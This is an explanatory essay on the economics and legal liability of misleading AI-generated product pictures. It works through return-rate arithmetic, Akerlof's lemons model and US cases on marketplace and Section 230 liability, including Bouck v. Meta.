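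The study can't show how common any of this is, because Rahman and Sultana sent the survey to their own contacts and to Facebook trading groups, and found interviewees by asking participants to suggest others. But it does describe a large kind of commerce in which disappointed buyers aren't counted in any return rate.

Star ratings can hide complaints too. Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews claimed that AI had written it. These complaints were about authorship rather than images, but a shopper who looks only at a lamp's average rating could similarly miss repeated complaints that its picture was misleading.

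### When a misleading picture pays

A seller can gain from a picture even if it leads to more returns. Call the old return rate r and the increase in conversion g. With the same number of visitors, the seller keeps exactly as many sales as before if the new return rate is

r′ = 1 − (1 − r) / (1 + g)

With Alibaba's increase of 17.27 per cent and an old return rate of 30 per cent, this gives 1 − 0.70/1.1727, or about 40.3 per cent. The return rate could therefore rise by about ten percentage points before the seller kept fewer sales than before. The table shows this limit for other old return rates and for Vipshop's smaller increase.

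| Old return rate | Limit if conversion rises 4.73% | Limit if conversion rises 17.27% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 23.3% |
| 19.3% (American online average) | 22.9% | 31.2% |
| 30% | 33.2% | 40.3% |

Suppose 10,000 people visit the listing for the polyester coat. With an honest photograph, 500 of them buy it, 150 send it back and 350 keep it. With the generated picture, which makes it look like wool, 586 buy it. As before, 30 per cent of buyers, or 176, return it for ordinary reasons. Another 100 notice that it isn't wool, and 36 of them get a refund, in line with the Auros survey.

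The return rate is now about 36 per cent, and the seller keeps 374 sales, 24 more than with the photograph. The other 64 buyers who noticed have paid for a coat they didn't want, but they aren't counted as returns, so a manager who saw only the totals might call the picture a success.

Whether the false picture earns the seller more than the honest photograph depends on what a return costs. If each kept sale earns £10 and each return costs £5 in postage and handling, the honest photograph earns £2,750 and the false picture £2,680. If buyers pay their own return postage and a return costs the seller only £2, the honest photograph earns £3,200 and the false picture £3,316. Bad reviews could wipe out that £116 gain over the following months if the shop is still trading under the same name.

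## Who should answer for a false product picture

A seller who passes off polyester as wool can profit because other people bear much of the cost. Some buyers keep a coat they didn't want. Sellers of real wool coats also lose money, although their pictures are accurate.

### How false pictures hurt honest sellers

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained this second loss using second-hand cars. An owner learns whether a car is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

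In Akerlof's numerical model, the quality x of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both would gain from every sale if both knew x. At a price p, owners offer only cars of quality p or less, which average p/2. Buyers therefore expect a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, and refuse to pay p. This happens at any price, so nobody sells a car.

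Suppose 100 sellers each offer one coat, and all of them use pictures of thick wool. Fifty of the coats are wool. Each costs its seller £90 and is worth £120 to a buyer. The other fifty are polyester, each costing £20 and worth £40. A buyer who knows these odds but can't tell the coats apart will pay at most £80, the average of £120 and £40. The wool sellers would lose at least £10 on every coat, so they stop selling. Buyers realise that only polyester is left and offer no more than £40. The pictures no longer deceive anybody, but fifty wool coats go unsold. Each sale would have gained the buyer and seller £30 between them, so the total loss is £1,500.

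Akerlof counted both cheated buyers' losses and lost trade of this kind as costs of dishonesty. Return rates and complaints don't measure the lost trade, because buyers can't return or complain about a coat that nobody lists.

The outcome depends on how common the false pictures are. If 70 of the 100 coats were wool, buyers would pay up to £96 and the wool sellers would stay, though they would earn less than they could with reliable pictures. They would leave if fewer than 62.5 per cent of the coats were wool. Real shoppers can also rely on reviews and familiar brands, so the trade in wool coats is unlikely to collapse completely. Akerlof expected such institutions to develop and named guarantees first, because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller.

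### Whether returns are enough

One view is that general consumer law and the right to return goods, which works like a guarantee, already protect buyers adequately. False product pictures were illegal before image generators existed. When a coat arrives that doesn't match its picture, the buyer sends it back and shops elsewhere next time. The FTC reasons similarly about cheap goods that are easy to judge. On this view, new duties would mainly add costs for sellers who already show their goods accurately.

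However, a guarantee deters a dishonest seller only if enough buyers use it. Suppose the polyester seller can sell her coat honestly for £40 and earn £20. With the false picture she charges £120 and earns £100 on each coat that a buyer keeps. She refunds anyone who returns the coat, pays £8 for the postage and can sell the coat again. If a share u of her buyers return it, she earns on average

100(1 − u) − 8u

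pounds per order. This is more than £20 unless over 74 per cent of buyers return the coat. At the 36 per cent refund rate in the Auros survey, she would earn about £61 per order, three times what she earns honestly. Buyers may be readier to return a £120 coat than the goods in that survey, and bad reviews would eventually cost her sales, but the gap is large.

Supporters of relying on consumer law could answer that the remedy is too small and lawmakers should increase it. If the same 36 per cent of buyers also received damages of three times the price, as Chinese law allows for fraud, the seller would lose about £68 per order. This estimate holds only if buyers can prove intent and find the seller, and the seller can pay.

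### The seller, who has the goods

Marketplaces and their allies argue that the seller alone should answer, because the seller chose the goods and wrote the listing. Amazon made this argument in Loomis v. Amazon, a California case about a hoverboard that caught fire (reproduced in Dolan Law Firm's *Amazon Product Liability Case California*, 2024). Amazon described itself as a service provider that gave sellers an online storefront, and it warned that making it liable would raise prices for consumers and costs for small businesses. In August 2026, RILA, an American retail trade association, argued in *Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. Amazon et al* (2026) that marketplaces should not be strictly liable for other companies' sales even if they store and ship the goods.

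The argument is stronger for pictures than for hoverboards. The seller may not know about a hidden battery fault either, but anyone holding a coat can compare it with its picture in a minute.

But a court often can't reach the seller. The only other defendant in Loomis never appeared. In Bolger v. Amazon, an earlier California case about an exploding laptop battery, two defendants failed to appear and the plaintiff could serve a third only in China. Some sellers also forward orders to a factory and never handle the goods, so they lack the knowledge the argument depends on.

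A defender of the seller-only view could reply that sellers should therefore be made easier to find. A marketplace could verify their identities, as EU law requires, and hold back their takings until buyers have had time to complain. These measures would solve much of the problem, but anyone who proposes them accepts that the marketplace must act too.

### The marketplace, which sees the complaints

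In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that, on grounds of efficiency, the law should place a cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily get the right party to act. They add that a society may also care about how a rule distributes wealth.

Under the first rule, the seller should answer for an honest mistake, because the seller only has to look at the coat to catch it. The rule works poorly against a shop that plans to vanish next month, because liability won't make its owner more careful. A marketplace can still influence that owner by withholding money or removing the listing.

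In *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*, Sharkey (2020) applied Calabresi's idea to dangerous products and concluded that Amazon was the "cheapest cost avoider" because it receives reports of defects, can remove products and can pressure sellers. Judge Wiley reasoned the same way in a separate opinion in Loomis, quoting Amazon's own account. Amazon said it had blocked more than three billion suspect listings in 2018, analysed tens of millions of customer reviews a week, and could trace and warn everyone who had bought a particular product.

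These abilities would help with false pictures too. A buyer sees only one coat, but the marketplace can see that forty buyers have complained that coats from six shops using the same picture aren't wool. The marketplace also profits from the sale. Amazon's referral fee in Loomis was 15 per cent. At that rate, a marketplace earns £18 when a polyester coat sells as wool for £120, and £6 when it sells as polyester for £40.

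Suppose a marketplace asks for a fresh photograph of the coat, including its fabric label, after five similar complaints. The request costs the marketplace and the seller £5 each in time. If stopping a false listing at that point saves fifty more buyers £20 each, the total saving is £1,000. The requests would then cover their cost if only one in a hundred stopped such a listing.

Critics can object that a fire is much easier to recognise than an overly flattering picture. A marketplace that had to compensate every disappointed buyer might remove any doubtful listing, including accurate ones from small sellers who can't afford a dispute. In *Amazon Is Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items*, the law professor Goldman saw the Bolger ruling as a sign that online marketplaces were doomed.

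That objection is strongest against automatic liability. A duty to investigate after several complaints would be much lighter, and it would cover cases where someone else has already found the problem. Planet Green's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) describes such a case. Planet Green, which refurbishes printer cartridges, says it gave Amazon detailed evidence that other sellers were passing off newly made copies as remanufactured cartridges, and that Amazon took no effective action in more than a year of discussions. Planet Green competes with those sellers, and no court tested its account because Amazon won on legal grounds.

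### Section 230 and the Amazon cases

Amazon's main defence was Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else. The platform loses this protection for content that it helped to create or develop. To decide whether it did, federal courts in the western states ask whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

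In *Planet Green Cartridges, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 barred the claims about sellers' listings. Amazon's promotional emails, search tools and extensive control over sellers did not make it a co-author of the listings. Section 230 did not protect Amazon from claims over false labels on cartridges it imported and distributed itself, because an ordinary shop would have no such immunity. Those claims still failed because other companies had written the labels and Amazon had no legal duty to prevent their false statements.

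The Supreme Court left the ruling in place in November 2025 (Robertson, 2025, *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings*). The ruling is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, but a buyer who sued Amazon over a coat picture a seller uploaded would probably lose for the same reasons.

Buyers have had more success when a product injured someone or damaged property. Under strict liability, a company that helps distribute a defective product can be liable for the harm even if it was careful. In Loomis, the court treated Amazon as a link in the chain of distribution for a hoverboard it had never touched, because it took the order and payment, passed messages between buyer and seller, and kept a percentage.

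American courts disagree about whether a marketplace operator is liable for products that others sell through it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), which supported Amazon, reported that the Texas Supreme Court ruled in Amazon's favour because the company never owned the goods. In *Pickard v. Amazon.com* (2024), Judge Crain held for the Louisiana Supreme Court that a marketplace operator was a "seller" under the state's product liability law. *Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. John Doe Battery Manufacturer* (Stras, 2026) concerned a replacement phone battery that a Chinese company had sold through Amazon. The battery burst into flames at the buyer's workplace and caused $3,881,280 in damage. The federal appeals court asked the Minnesota Supreme Court whether Amazon was strictly liable, and the Minnesota court does not appear to have answered by early December 2026.

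*Platform Liability Is Expanding* (Etemad and Kilger, 2026) also describes a Washington ruling that let negligence claims proceed against Amazon for allegedly promoting a toxic chemical despite known risks. The privacy group EPIC, which supported the claims, argues in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* that Amazon's customer data gives it more insight into how customers are likely to use products.

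None of this helps the buyer of a polyester coat much, because the coat is safe and she has lost only money. Her claim also depends on what the listing showed, whereas the Bolger court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim there concerned Amazon's own part in the sale. The buyer of a phone battery may therefore have a claim against Amazon in some states if it explodes, but probably not if it has half the capacity shown in the picture.

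### Pictures the platform generates itself

Section 230 may not protect a platform whose own software produced the false part of a picture. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length from the most relevant ruling, issued in March 2026. In that case, investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers.

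Chief Judge Seeborg of the federal district court in northern California refused to dismiss Bouck v. Meta under Section 230. He pointed to a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about earning 10 per cent a week. The tool added lines, including a promise of steady weekly income from "our proven system". The judge accepted that the tool would not have written this without a prompt from the advertiser, but he still regarded the words as Meta's creation.

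On the same day, the judge dismissed a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta. Goldman (2026) writes in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the plaintiffs in Suddeth complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

Suppose a marketplace's own tool edits a photograph of the polyester coat. If the tool only adds a street behind the coat, the marketplace has contributed nothing false about the fabric, and Section 230 would probably still apply. If the tool makes the polyester look like wool without being asked, the marketplace itself has created the false part of the picture. If the seller asked for wool, the reasoning in Bouck suggests that the marketplace helped create the false picture and can't rely on Section 230, although the seller is clearly responsible too.

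The law is far from settled. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge had to assume the investors' allegations were true, and that higher courts may never adopt his view. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts Bouck with a 2024 decision in which the same district court upheld a platform's protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) about chatbots thought Section 230 "almost certainly" did not cover AI-generated content.

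The investors eventually lost Bouck in June 2026, when the judge dismissed it because a federal statute blocks state-law claims of this kind about securities. That statute wouldn't affect a claim about a coat, but losing immunity doesn't make a platform liable. To show that the platform aided a fraud, a coat buyer would have to prove that it knew about the fraud. The judge thought a jury could infer knowledge in Bouck because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous", but that would be harder to infer from a believable picture of a wool coat for £120.

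The law professor Tushnet (2026) criticised this part of the ruling in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. She argued that the judge was penalising Meta for having an automated review of advertisements instead of none. If other courts follow the judge, a cautious marketplace might check fewer pictures, which would be worse for buyers.

### The maker of the generator

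In Bouck, one company ran both the tool and the platform. But many sellers use tools from companies that have no part in the sale, and EU law requires the providers of those tools to mark the output as generated. Arguably, more should be asked of a company that sells a tool specifically for product photography, because it knows that shoppers will rely on the pictures when deciding what to buy. Virginia and Oregon's suits over the chatbot Grok rest on a related argument about missing safeguards.

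A company that makes an image tool could keep the product's original pixels by default, as Pinterest's tool does. Where the model has to redraw the product, software could compare the result with the seller's photograph, highlight changes to colour, outline or printed text, and show the seller both pictures before she publishes one. None of this requires access to the physical product. Keeping the original pixels doesn't prevent every defect, but the toolmaker can reduce defects for every seller at once, which by Calabresi's test is probably cheaper than leaving each seller to find them alone.

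Toolmakers can object that they cannot know whether the seller's photograph shows the coat she will send. A dishonest seller could also switch to a general-purpose generator or run an open model on her own computer, and the duty would then burden only the companies that serve honest sellers. These objections are a good argument against making toolmakers guarantee that pictures match the goods, but a weaker one against making them responsible for changes their own software introduces, since honest sellers are the most likely to publish such changes without noticing.

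Generator companies' terms of use make users responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and forbade them to present it as human-made. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, updated the same month, banned fraud, scams and other deception, as well as passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive.

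Terms like these let a company close a deceptive seller's account, but they give the buyer little because they are an agreement between the company and the seller. A platform's terms may contain no promises even to people who have agreed to them. The investors in Bouck argued that Meta's terms obliged it to keep scam advertisements away, but the judge, as Tushnet recounts, read the terms as obliging users not to post such advertisements.

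How much a company could reasonably check depends on the information it has. The table compares three kinds of tool a seller might use to make the coat picture.

| Tool | What its operator has to go on | What its operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose generator | The prompt and any uploaded photograph, often with no sign that the picture is for a listing | Whether an edit changed the coat, if the seller uploaded a photograph |
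| Product-photography tool | Usually a photograph of the coat, and the knowledge that the picture will help to sell it | Colour, outline, pattern and text against that photograph, before the seller publishes the picture |
| Marketplace's built-in tool | The photograph, the listing text, the price, complaints, returns and customers' pictures, and sometimes the coat itself in a warehouse | The picture against the stated fabric before the sale, and against buyers' photographs and complaints afterwards |

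If the seller uploads a photograph of somebody else's wool coat, the first two operators can only confirm that the new picture matches that photograph. The marketplace might notice that the listing says polyester, or that several buyers have posted pictures of a thinner fabric. It can also trace repeated complaints to a particular edit and correct the tool, whereas the maker of a general-purpose generator will rarely hear that a buyer was disappointed.
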